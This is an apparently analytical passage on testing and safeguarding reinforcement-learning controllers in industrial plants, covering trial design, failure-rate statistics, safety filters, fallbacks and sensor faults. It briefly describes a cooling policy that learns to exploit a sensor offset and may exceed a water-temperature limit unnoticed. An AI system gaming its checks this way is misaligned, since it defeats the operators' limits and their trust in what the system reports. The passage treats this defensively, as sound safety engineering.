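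All six gains are positive, but they would be even if the recommendations were useless, because the highest value in a test can't be lower than the starting value. Random variation also makes the maximum gain look larger. If efficiency didn't change but readings varied around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 30 independent readings would be about 0.4 points above a typical starting value, which is close to what the developers report. The actual variation at these plants may be smaller, but a reader needs to know it to interpret a maximum.

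An average over the whole test would be more informative than the peak, and an average over several weeks would be more informative still. The developers' estimate of annual coal savings assumes that the improvement lasts all year, but a peak in a one-hour test doesn't support that assumption.

The tests also did not include a comparable period in which operators ran the boiler without the recommender, so other changes could have caused some of the gain. For instance, plants regularly blow soot off their boiler tubes, which improves heat transfer and lowers exhaust temperature. A test that began shortly after this cleaning would show an improvement whatever the policy recommended. Operators may also run a boiler more carefully when researchers are watching. If the team chose to start a test when efficiency was unusually low, efficiency would probably have risen anyway.

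Other measurements make a real improvement more plausible. In the first Langfang test, the exhaust temperature fell by up to 9.8 °C. By a common engineering rule, boiler efficiency rises about one percentage point for every 20 °C drop in exhaust temperature, which would account for most of that test's 0.56-point gain. In the third test, unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. Better combustion should produce both changes. However, engineers often calculate boiler efficiency from exhaust temperature and unburnt carbon. If these plants did so, the measurements don't independently confirm the efficiency gain. Soot cleaning would also lower the exhaust temperature.

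Each test took place at a single load setting, and the three at Langfang were all on summer afternoons within one week. Zhan and colleagues don't describe a test during a mill failure, a rapid change in load or a switch to unfamiliar coal. The tests are reasonable evidence that operators can follow the advice for an hour or two in ordinary conditions, and that it may improve combustion. They are weak evidence for the size of the benefit and almost no evidence about rare failures.

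### Longer trials on real equipment

Other teams have tested reinforcement learning for much longer, mostly in closed-loop mode. The results in the table aren't directly comparable, because each percentage refers to a different quantity.

| Trial | Design | Duration | Comparison | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThermal, two coal plants | Before and after, advisory | Six tests of 1 to 2 hours | Value at the start | Maximum gains of 0.31 to 0.65 points | The developers |
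| Cooling of two commercial sites | Alternating days, closed-loop | About 3 months each | Tuned rule-based controller | 9% and 13% less energy | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| Data-centre cooling, two server rooms | Periods of similar load, and two 14-day blocks, closed-loop | Over 2,000 hours in total | PID controllers | 14 to 21% less air-unit energy, relative to server energy | The developers and a company that part-funded the work |
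| Meta data-centre pilot | Closed-loop in one region | From 2021, for "the past couple years" by 2024 | Original airflow setpoint | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | Meta |
| Chemical distillation column | Before and after, closed-loop | 35 days, then most of a year | Earlier manual control | 40% less steam | Plant owner and supplier |

#### Commercial cooling

Luo and colleagues used the best design of the five. The policy and the existing controller ran the building on alternate days, so the weather was similar for both. Because a week has an odd number of days, whichever ran the building one Monday did not run it the next. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous day's settings still affected the building. It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared hours only within each group.

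The comparison was also demanding, because the team had tuned the existing controller while preparing the sites. The policy saved 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic, and 9% at a university campus. It saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran near capacity and the policy had fewer choices. Both trials took place between seasons, so they don't show how much the policy would save over a full summer.

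The team retrained the policy every day and fixed software faults along the way, so the savings came from a changing series of policies, not from one that an owner could install. The team also reports the savings without a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably consistent with the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* fairly describes the evidence as two field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

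#### Data-centre cooling

Zhan and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by a room's air-cooling units as a share of the energy used by its servers. This share was 14 to 21% lower under the policy than under PID control. The measure includes the fans that move air through the room but not the chillers that supply the cold water. In one room, the air units' consumption fell from about 6.0% of the servers' electricity to 4.9%, a saving of a little over 1% of the servers' electricity. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* repeats the 14–21% figure as "energy savings" without specifying that it covers only the air-cooling units.

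The policy tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly, which could shift some of the electricity use to the chillers and pumps. The team checked pump speed and water temperature before and after the policy took over each room. Both were stable, but the check lasted only about two days per room and didn't measure the chillers' electricity use, so a small increase at a central plant would be easy to miss.

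The 21% figure comes from comparing 24 hours in November, when the policy controlled every unit in the room, with PID readings from early May. Other conditions could have changed in those six months. But the team also reports a similar fall within two days of a handover that November, so the season probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

In a longer comparison, the policy controlled four units for 14 days, and the units then returned to PID control for the next 14. The policy used less energy across all the server loads in that period. But with only one changeover, a filter replacement or a change in the water supply around the same date would look like an effect of the policy. Switching between the two controllers every day over the same 28 days would have provided much stronger evidence.

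The team also compared methods in a small test room with 22 servers, at three loads, for six hours at a time. Among the methods that kept the room below its temperature limit, the new policy used the least energy. The comparison included model predictive control, which many studies leave out. The result is useful evidence for the algorithm, but controlling one air-conditioning unit is much easier than controlling a commercial server room.

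#### Meta's pilot

Meta let its policy set the airflow directly in one data-centre region, and reports that temperatures stayed within the permitted range. It doesn't describe a period of alternating control. A one-week chart plots the policy's airflow setpoint beside the original one, and Meta notes that it can convert the difference into fan energy.

If Meta estimated its savings this way, the estimate may be too high, and the two-year duration can't correct for that. Engineers can calculate what a rule-based controller would request because its rule is a formula, but the formula uses temperatures and pressures that the policy has already changed. If the original controller had been running, those conditions would have been different, and it might have requested less air than the chart suggests.

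#### Chemical distillation

The control-equipment maker Yokogawa (2022) and the chemical company JSR reported that their policy ran the Japanese distillation column for 35 consecutive days without anyone having to take over manually, and that all the product was fit to ship. Before the run, they used past data and then live data to check whether the policy was stable, whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied.

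The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, reported stable operation for almost a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C. The same policy stayed in use after the plant was modified. Steam consumption was 40% lower than under manual control, counting only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level. By 2026 the policy had run for more than four years in routine production without model-related problems, according to an ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored.

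No control period ran alongside this trial, but a 40% reduction sustained for nearly a year is hard to attribute to chance or weather. Other changes at the plant could have contributed, so the exact size of the effect is less certain. The companies chose a task that conventional controllers had failed to automate. The result supports using reinforcement learning for such tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether the method should replace a controller that already works or can coordinate dozens of boiler valves.

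#### How far the evidence extends

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists further deployments, including cooling at sites of the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and heating and ventilation in a 15,000-square-metre building in Northern Europe. But deployments are not controlled trials, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (September 2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up as cooling algorithms have become more sophisticated.

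Engineers have more time to correct a mistake in cooling or distillation than in switching power lines, so an owner should not treat years of good results from a distillation column as evidence that reinforcement learning can be trusted on a power grid.

### Designing a trial with alternating control

Suppose an owner wants to know whether a boiler recommender raises average efficiency by 0.3 percentage points. Operators use it on some days and run the boiler normally on the others. Assume that daily average efficiency has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 points, though a real owner would calculate σ from the plant's records. With n days of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

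The owner wants a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% *power*, meaning that it will detect a true gain δ of 0.3 points four times out of five. For that, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the false-positive rate and 0.84 for the power. Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 44.

The trial therefore needs about 44 independent days per arm, or 88 in total. Halving the gain the owner wants to detect would quadruple the number of days. If comparing days with similar load and coal halves the standard deviation, about 11 days per arm would be enough.

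Advisory mode makes the gain harder to detect. If operators follow half the advice and get half the benefit, the measured gain falls to 0.15 points and the trial needs about 175 days per arm. The owner should record which recommendations operators carried out, but still count every day in the arm it was assigned to. Leaving out days when operators ignored the advice would remove many of the days when the advice was poor. Hours when a closed-loop policy handed control to the fallback should be counted for the same reason.

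#### Correlated days

Days are rarely independent. A delivery of poor coal may lower efficiency all week, so seven readings from that week contain less information than seven from different weeks. Let ρ be the correlation between one day and the next, with the correlation fading steadily over longer gaps. If each arm runs as one long block, the required number of days grows by a factor of about

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

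If ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the trial needs about 130 days per arm instead of 44, and a 14-day block provides only about as much information as five independent days.

Switching every day largely avoids this problem, because neighbouring days have similar coal and weather, and the comparison cancels out what they share. The requirement can fall below 44 days per arm. However, daily switching only works if the effects of one day's settings disappear quickly. Luo and colleagues could discard two hours of data after each handover, but soot in a boiler may take days to build up. The owner might then switch weekly, which would need about 80 days per arm at ρ = 0.5, plus any days discarded after each change.

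More frequent readings don't solve the problem either. If any two hourly readings from the same day have a correlation of 0.5, 24 of them give about as much information as two independent readings. An analyst who treats 88 days as 2,112 independent hours will greatly overstate the certainty of the results.

#### Keeping the comparison fair

A coin toss should decide which day of each pair uses the recommender. If the pattern were fixed, staff might unintentionally favour the recommender by scheduling maintenance or difficult coal for the days without it. As in simulation, engineers should tune the existing controller properly before the comparison begins.

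Operators in an advisory trial know which days use the recommender, and may copy its better recommendations on the other days, which makes the measured benefit too small. The measured benefit will be too large if operators make a special effort on the days they use the recommender. The owner can reduce this second error by asking operators to pay the same attention to efficiency every day, and by running the trial long enough for the novelty to wear off.

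The main result should be something the plant pays for, such as coal used per unit of electricity sent out. The analysis also needs to include other costs the policy might increase, such as ammonia, fan power and valve maintenance. Before the analysis begins, someone who doesn't know which days belong to which arm can decide which readings are faulty.

The team should fix the length of the trial in advance. If it checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The trial should still end immediately if it meets one of the safety stop criteria.

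### Evidence of benefit and evidence of safety

A trial can measure savings within a few months because every day provides a reading. Dangerous failures are so rare that most trials will contain none even if the policy is unsafe, so a successful efficiency trial is poor evidence of safety.

The rule of dividing three by the number of failure-free hours assumes that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

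e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3/T.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 hours, the limit that applies to claims for a plant's ordinary control system, the owner needs 300,000 hours without a failure. That would take one unit about 34 years of continuous running. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

The chemical plant's 35-day run lasted 840 hours. Even if it had no dangerous failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. The real rate is presumably lower, but the run was too short to rule that out. Four years of continuous operation without a dangerous failure would lower the bound to about one in 11,700 hours, still more than eight times the target rate. The plant also shut down for maintenance during that time, so it ran for fewer hours than this assumes.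 A record free of "model-related problems" could still include dangerous events, because someone had to decide which problems the model caused.

The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, which may not hold because a boiler ages, its coal changes, and the developers may retrain the policy. If they retrain DeepThermal every three months, each version runs for about 2,200 hours, enough for an upper bound of only one failure in about 730 hours. Adding the hours of successive versions assumes that retraining never makes the policy more dangerous, which the operating record alone cannot establish.

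Hours of normal running provide no evidence about how the policy handles rare events such as a fan failure. The owner should report separately how many times each kind of event has occurred and how the policy responded.

Common warning signs can provide earlier evidence. An alternating trial can compare how often the plant approaches a limit, raises an alarm or triggers the protection system in each arm. Suppose normal operation produces 20 low-oxygen alarms in 44 days and the recommender produces 35. If the alarms are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time, and the owner should investigate before going further. Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their policy stayed within the limits about as often as the existing controller. However, these counts cover only the dangers that somebody thought to measure, and the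 risk of an explosion may differ between the arms even if the number of alarms is the same.

#### Pooling several sites

Several plants can accumulate hours faster than one. Thirty-four units would reach 300,000 hours in about a year, while four units, one at each of DeepThermal's plants, would take between eight and nine years. These hours can be combined to estimate a single failure rate only if the plants are similar, run the same software and report failures in the same way.

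DeepThermal doesn't meet the first condition very well, because the actions and training records differ between plants. A safe year at Nanning is some evidence that the shared training method is safe, but much weaker evidence that the policy at Langfang is.

A low average failure rate can also hide a dangerous unit. Suppose 33 of 34 units never fail, while the last has one dangerous failure a year on average. The pooled rate is about one failure per 298,000 hours, well below the limit. The last unit's rate is one per 8,760 hours, more than eleven times the limit. Even so, that unit has a 37% chance of completing the year without a dangerous failure.

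If every site installs the same faulty update, they may all fail in the same conditions, so 34 units protect less against surprise than 34 independent systems would. A hot summer or a common sensor fault could affect many of them at once. Sites that had trouble may also stop using the recommender and drop out of the record. A supplier who presents pooled hours should therefore list every site that ever ran the system, including those that switched it off, and give the hours and failures for each software version.

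## Checking each recommendation before it is carried out

Live trials are too short to reveal how a policy behaves in rare conditions, so a plant also needs a way to stop bad recommendations. A *safety filter* is software that checks each recommended action and blocks or corrects it before it reaches the equipment, but it does not replace the protection system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, divides a filter into a monitor, which evaluates the proposed action, and a mechanism that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one.

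### How a filter handles one recommendation

A hypothetical server room must stay below 27 °C. The servers warm the air by 0.5 °C a minute, and the cooling units at full power remove 0.8 °C a minute. The room is at 25 °C, and the policy recommends running the cooling at 20% for the next five minutes.

1. Check the measurements. The filter confirms that the readings are recent and physically plausible.
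2. Predict the effect. At 20%, the cooling removes 0.16 °C a minute, so the room would warm by 0.34 °C a minute and reach 26.7 °C.
3. Compare the prediction with the limits. The engineers have allowed 0.5 °C for prediction errors, so the filter accepts nothing above 26.5 °C, and the recommendation fails.
4. Accept, correct or reject the action. The smallest change that passes is to run the cooling at 25%, so the filter sends 25%.
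5. Hand over if necessary. If no setting passes, or the filter can't finish before its deadline, the fallback takes control.
6. Record the original recommendation, the action sent and the reason for any change.

Advisory mode complicates the fourth step because the operator may carry out only part of the advice. A filter could approve 30 of DeepThermal's settings as a set, but an operator could carry out part of that set in about a billion ways (2³⁰), most of which the filter never checked. If the screen lists the changes in a fixed order, the filter only has to check the state after each of the 30 changes. Alternatively, the filter could sit between the operator's controls and the equipment and check what the operator enters.

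### States with no safe exit

Suppose half the cooling units in the room now fail, so that full power removes only 0.4 °C a minute. The room will warm by at least 0.1 °C a minute whatever the policy does. At 26.5 °C it is still under its limit, but it will reach the limit within five minutes.

An action that breaks no limit now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish the states that satisfy the limits from the smaller set of states in which a controller can keep satisfying them. Their example is a car approaching a wall. If the car can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it can stop within a distance of d metres only if its speed is at most √(2d) metres per second. At 8 metres from the wall,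 the highest safe speed is 4 metres per second. A car travelling at 5 metres per second at that distance hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

A filter should keep the plant inside the smaller set. Nobody can calculate that set exactly for a boiler or a large grid, and the main kinds of filter handle this problem differently.

### Four kinds of filter

| Filter | What it checks | What it needs | Main weakness |
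|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | Each setting, and how fast it changes | Fixed numbers | Ignores most of what is happening in the plant |
| Shield that simulates the next step | The predicted state after the action | A fast, accurate simulator | Misses harm that appears later |
| Control barrier function | How fast the plant approaches the edge of the safe set | Equations for the plant and a formula for the safe set | Hard to construct for a complex plant |
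| Simplex | Whether the backup controller can still recover the plant | A verified backup and monitor | Only as good as the backup |

#### Range and rate limits

Luo and colleagues set 59 limits on their cooling policy's actions, including a range of 40 to 52 °F for chilled-water setpoints. Every recommender should have such limits, because checking them doesn't require a prediction, takes little compute and is easy to test.

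Limits on individual settings can still allow dangerous changes. A valve that may move five percentage points every ten minutes can move 30 points in an hour, and two settings that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), which uses data from the Frontier supercomputer, combines rate limits with a check that each proposed change keeps the system within the range of the model's training data. The study estimates savings from recorded data, so it doesn't test whether these checks would prevent harm in live operation.

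#### Shields

A shield simulates the proposed action and rejects it if the predicted state breaks a limit. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies a similar idea to racing cars, with a filter that passes or modifies each command in real time.

The simulation has to run long enough to reveal the harm. Luo and colleagues' model predicted 15 minutes ahead, but their chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before stopping a chiller, the system therefore had to determine whether the remaining ones could meet demand for two hours. The team used a set of rules for this decision instead of the learned model.

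#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, b(x), assigns a number to each state x. The number is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. *Physical AI* uses the standard model in which the state changes at a rate

ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u,

where u is the action, f(x) describes how the plant changes without it and G(x) describes its effect. The filter allows an action only if

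∇b(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αb(x),

where ∇b(x) is the gradient of b and α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which b changes. Far from the boundary b is large, so the plant may approach the boundary quickly. At the boundary b is zero, so the plant may not move any closer. If b starts at b₀, the condition keeps it at or above b₀e^(−αt) after a time t, so it never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one nearest to the policy's.

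In the server room, b can be 27 minus the temperature in °C. With α = 0.1 per minute, the room may warm by at most 0.2 °C a minute at 25 °C and 0.05 °C a minute at 26.5 °C. At 25 °C, the filter would therefore raise the recommended cooling from 20% to 37.5%.

After half the cooling fails, the room warms by 0.1 °C a minute even with the remaining cooling at full power. From 26 °C upwards, no action satisfies the condition. This gives ten minutes' warning before the room reaches 27 °C, but also shows that the engineers chose b for a room with working equipment. The guarantee holds only if every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies the condition.

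#### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified controller, such as a learned policy, with a simpler backup that engineers have verified. A monitor watches the plant and switches to the backup before the plant reaches a state from which the backup can't recover it. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the learned policy.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a system of this kind that prevents F-16 fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up. This is its only backup manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots could easily understand. The case is strong evidence that a filter can work without relying on the main controller, here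 an unconscious pilot. But an aircraft has an obvious escape route, upward, whereas a boiler can fail in several ways, and an action that prevents one failure may cause another.

Some filters simulate the backup controller to check whether it would still work after the proposed action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods by the set of states in which each does not change the policy's action. The larger this set, the less the filter reduces performance, provided that its predictions are right.

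### An N-1 check on a switching action

Under the N-1 rule, a grid must be able to keep working after the loss of any one component. For example, a city might use 300 megawatts, supplied by a distant power station through three lines that share the power equally. Lines A and B can each carry 200 megawatts, but line C can carry only 90. Line C is overloaded because its share is 100 megawatts, and the policy recommends disconnecting it.

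| Situation | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 200 | 200 | 90 |
| Now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After opening C | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| After opening C, then losing A | 0 | 300 | 0 |

The action relieves line C and leaves every line within its limit. A shield that simulates only the action would accept it. The N-1 check also simulates the loss of each remaining component and shows that losing A would put 300 megawatts on B. Protective relays would then disconnect B as well, and the city would lose its supply.

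A filter that can only block the action would leave the grid unsafe. If nobody does anything else, C stays overloaded, and losing A would put 150 megawatts on it.

Suppose the city has a generator that can produce 100 megawatts. Running it removes the overload by reducing the power on each line to about 67 megawatts, but losing A would still put 100 megawatts on C. If operators then open C, lines A and B carry 100 megawatts each. Losing either line puts 200 megawatts on the other, exactly its limit, and losing the generator puts 150 on each. Opening C, which the filter first rejected, is now part of the solution, so a useful grid filter needs to search for combinations of actions or pass the problem to someone who can.

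The example has few components and ignores voltage and other limits that a real check would include. On a grid with 1,000 components, checking 50 candidate actions takes about 50,000 simulations, one for each pairing of action and component. Engineers might want to shorten the list of components, but it should include the switches inside substations, such as the one whose opening led to the European grid split described earlier.

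### The April 2026 study of a shielded grid policy

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield in the Grid2Op simulator. A learned policy chooses between doing nothing and disconnecting one power line. The shield, a lower layer, simulates that choice one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed its limit. Malik calls this arrangement hierarchical and compares it with a "flat" policy that chooses low-level grid actions directly.

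Malik trained the policies on a 14-bus grid and tested them in runs of up to 200 steps. In ordinary conditions, adding the shield to the flat policy increased its average survival from 164 steps to 188. The table shows the tests with a forced line outage and those on a 118-bus grid not used in training. A loading of 1 means a line is at its limit.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per run |
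|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, line outage | Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14 buses, line outage | Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14 buses, line outage | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 118 buses | Flat policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 118 buses | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| 118 buses | Hierarchical policy without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
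| 118 buses | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The flat policy's survival after an outage more than tripled with the shield, which is the best evidence for using one. Yet the average peak loading was still 14% above the limit. This contradicts Malik's claim that safety is guaranteed at every step, whatever the policy proposes. A shield can block a harmful action, but it can't prevent an outage from overloading a line, and there may then be no action that removes the overload within one step.

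The shield contributed little to the hierarchical policy's result after an outage, since it blocked only one action in about 800 steps. Having fewer actions to choose from may explain more of the result, but the cause is uncertain because Malik didn't report a test of the hierarchical policy without the shield in these conditions. The test on the large grid was too easy to show whether the shield helps, because every controller survived every run and the flat policy without a shield did almost as well as the full system.

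All of this took place in simulation, and the shield had access to the simulator's own model of the grid, which no control room has. Malik acknowledges that real use would need a fast and reliable substitute. The shield checks the proposed action without simulating the loss of another component, so it could accept the switching action in the N-1 example. The paper also describes the design inconsistently. The main text sets the limit at 100% of a line's capacity and replaces a blocked action with the nearest safe one, while the appendix sets the limit at 98% and replaces a blocked action with doing nothing. The text still contains a note about missing figures. The study gives reasonable grounds for testing shields further, but it is weak evidence for using one on a live grid.

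### Google's safeguards and later cooling systems

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an earlier system that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible actions. The system discarded low-confidence actions and, from the remaining actions within the operators' limits, chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checked the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out.

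Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- continuous monitoring for broken limits;
- automatic transfer to a neutral state if the system breaks one;
- a smooth transfer, to avoid sudden changes;
- the two layers of checks, in the cloud and on site;
- constant communication between the cloud and the site;
- estimates of uncertainty;
- conventional rules as a backup;
- human override at any time.

Together these safeguards cover every step of a filter. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30% compared with historical performance, even though they deliberately restricted the system to a narrow operating range. They don't report how often each safeguard intervened or whether any failed, so their account is better evidence that the design is sensible than that it is reliable. They also don't call the system reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked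 at Google, later described their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar.

Luo and colleagues' 2022 account is more informative because it describes problems that arose. Some limits conflicted, and sometimes no action satisfied them all, so the fallback took over. It also took over if the policy exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance. The building's own system could also modify an action before passing it to the equipment.

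A second layer of checks provides less protection than it appears to if it shares a weakness with the first. If both use the same faulty temperature sensor, or engineers copied the same mistaken limit into both, the second check will accept the same bad action as the first.

### What the guarantee depends on

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a filter's model-based guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

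A small error could make the final plan in the N-1 example unsafe. If the city uses 5% more power than the filter assumed, demand is 315 megawatts and the lines must bring in 215. Losing line A would then overload line B by 7.5%, although the plan passed the check. Engineers can add a safety margin, but they need to base it on the simulator's largest errors in similar conditions, because a margin based on the average error would be too small.

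The limits may also be wrong or incomplete. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to list every limit in advance. One limit was a formula of nested minimums and maximums that depended on half a dozen measurements and settings. An error in such a formula could go unnoticed for months. Engineers should therefore test each limit by giving the filter an action that breaks it and confirming that the filter responds.

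How thoroughly owners must verify a filter depends on what they rely on it to do. If the safety argument depends on the filter to prevent an explosion, the filter performs a safety function, and the integrity levels discussed earlier apply to it. A filter made of neural networks would be poorly suited to this, for the same reasons as a learned protection trip. It can still improve everyday operation, as long as a conventional filter or the protection system covers the serious hazards.

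### Faulty and manipulated measurements

The policy and the filter often depend on the same sensors, so one bad reading can cause errors in both. If a thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the policy will recommend too little cooling and the filter will approve it.

In a case described by Luo and colleagues, the water temperature limit was 45 °F, as measured by a sensor in the main supply pipe. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher for the same water, so the policy learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F in the main pipe. The team presents this as a useful correction for a miscalibrated sensor, which is right if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the main pipe's sensor was wrong, the water was actually at 47 °F, and the policy had learned to exceed the limit without the filter detecting it. Correcting the chiller's sensor creates another risk, because a setpoint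 of 47 °F will then produce water at 47 °F until the policy adapts.

Old readings are also a problem. When a measurement was missing, Luo and colleagues' system could use a recent one instead, which is reasonable for a quantity that changes slowly. But in the invented server room, a ten-minute-old reading could be wrong by 5 °C if the cooling had stopped. The filter should have a maximum reading age for each sensor and treat any older reading as missing.

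Using several sensors is safer than relying on one. With three thermometers, the filter can use the middle reading, so one faulty thermometer has little effect. This fails if a technician made the same calibration error on all three. Comparing different kinds of measurement provides a second check. If the servers are using more electricity and the fans have slowed, but the temperature reading hasn't changed for half an hour, something is probably wrong.

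An attacker could also cause these problems deliberately. CISA warns that someone could manipulate an AI system's data, models or software to bypass safety measures. Tests for random faults may miss this manipulation, because an attacker can choose false values that look plausible and agree with one another. The filter should therefore run separately from the recommender and have its own access controls. Nobody should be able to change the filter's limits through the recommender's software, and at least one measurement behind each serious limit should reach the filter by a separate route.

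CISA also recommends sending data out of the plant's control network without giving an AI system lasting access to that network. This suits an advisory recommender, because a person can enter its output by hand. A closed-loop system in the cloud, such as Google's, has to send commands back into the network. The on-site check is then more important because it is the last one before the commands reach the equipment.

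### Abstaining when the model is uncertain

A recommender can also *abstain*, making no recommendation and leaving control to the fallback. To decide when to abstain, it usually measures how much the predictions of several models differ. Luo and colleagues built this into their check on predicted limits. In their trials, they used ten networks and added a safety margin of one standard deviation to the average prediction. Suppose the networks predict an average of 26.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the limit is 27 °C. The action passes the check with a margin of one standard deviation, which gives a total of 26.7 °C, but fails with a margin of two, which gives 27.2 °C.

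Disagreement between the networks is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they share the same records, inputs and general design and so can share the same mistake. Ten networks that ignored the actions, as early versions of Luo and colleagues' model did, would all predict that a dangerous action had no effect. A drifting sensor would skew all ten predictions in the same way. In a state far from the training data, the networks may disagree, as the method assumes, or they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

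Before relying on the uncertainty estimate, an owner can test whether it rises in unfamiliar conditions. The developers remove a known condition from the training data, such as the hottest fortnight or all the records for one type of coal, then retrain the models and run them on the removed records. If the errors grow but the uncertainty estimate does not, the estimate can't be used to decide when the recommender should abstain. A separate check on how far the present state is from the training data can help, although, like DeepThermal's density score, it may miss a single extreme value.

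Learning during operation can work against abstention. Luo and colleagues' system spent 5% of its decisions exploring, or about 14 a day at one decision every five minutes. For those decisions, it removed any action it predicted would break a limit, then favoured promising actions it was uncertain about. Exploration produced useful data in a building where a mistake might make people uncomfortable. A boiler's owner should switch exploration off unless a separate safety case covers it.

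If a recommender abstains whenever the weather is extreme, operators lose its help when the plant is hardest to run. The owner should record how often the recommender abstains and in which conditions, and exclude those conditions from any claim about its benefits.

### Designing the fallback

Every filter relies on a fallback, which has to work from whatever state the policy has left the plant in. A controller that has run a plant safely for years may have done so within a narrower range of conditions than the policy uses. Engineers should therefore start fallback tests at the edges of the policy's permitted range.

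The fallback also needs enough time to work. Suppose a fault turns off the cooling in the invented server room just after a check. Up to five minutes pass before the next check, switching to the fallback takes one minute, and the cooling needs three more to take effect. The room could warm by 4.5 °C in those nine minutes, so it must be no warmer than 22.5 °C when the fault occurs. At 25 °C, as in the earlier example, it would overheat before the fallback worked. Checking every 30 seconds cuts the longest delay to four and a half minutes and raises the highest safe starting temperature to 24.75 °C. More frequent checks can therefore improve safety and efficiency.

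The right fallback depends on the fault. If the policy fails, the conventional controller can take over the cooling units. If the units themselves have failed, the conventional controller would send commands to the same broken equipment, so the data centre has to start backup cooling or reduce the servers' workload. If the connection to the cloud fails, the fallback must run on site. On an overloaded grid, holding the present settings cannot serve as the fallback, as the N-1 example showed.

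Returning control to the policy needs its own rule. If the filter returns control as soon as the plant is back within its limits, the policy may repeat the same action, and control may switch between the policy and the backup every few minutes, which wears out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues describe *latched* designs, in which the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed delay or a person's approval. Luo and colleagues required the equipment company to switch the policy back on manually. This is sensible after the plant breaks a limit, but a delay may be enough after a brief loss of data.

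False alarms matter too. A filter that checks an action every five minutes and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones will raise about three false alarms a day. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single unnecessary recovery would lead pilots to switch off the F-16 system. A plant manager might likewise switch off a filter that keeps interrupting a policy for no visible reason.

### Whether a strong filter makes trust in the policy unnecessary

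Work by Hobbs and colleagues supports a strong argument for filters. A verified filter keeps the system safe whatever the main controller proposes, so engineers don't have to understand the neural network or repeat the safety verification each time it is retrained. For a system such as DeepThermal, which its developers can retrain every few months, a filter would save a lot of work. It would also avoid the problem that no version runs long enough to establish a low failure rate.

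This argument works for the hazards that the filter covers, in the conditions for which engineers have verified the filter. Elsewhere, the policy's quality still matters. A boiler policy could stay within every limit and still burn 1% more coal than the operators did. At full output, that would waste over 15,000 tons a year, almost four times what DeepThermal's developers expect to save. The filter would not prevent this, so only a controlled trial can show whether the policy is worth using. The policy could also cause slow damage that no limit covers, such as corrosion.

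A filter also lets through more dangerous actions when a poor policy proposes more of them. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the policy proposes one dangerous action a year, the filter misses one about every 1,000 years. If the policy proposes ten a day, the filter misses between three and four a year. Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter should not replace all confidence in the main controller.

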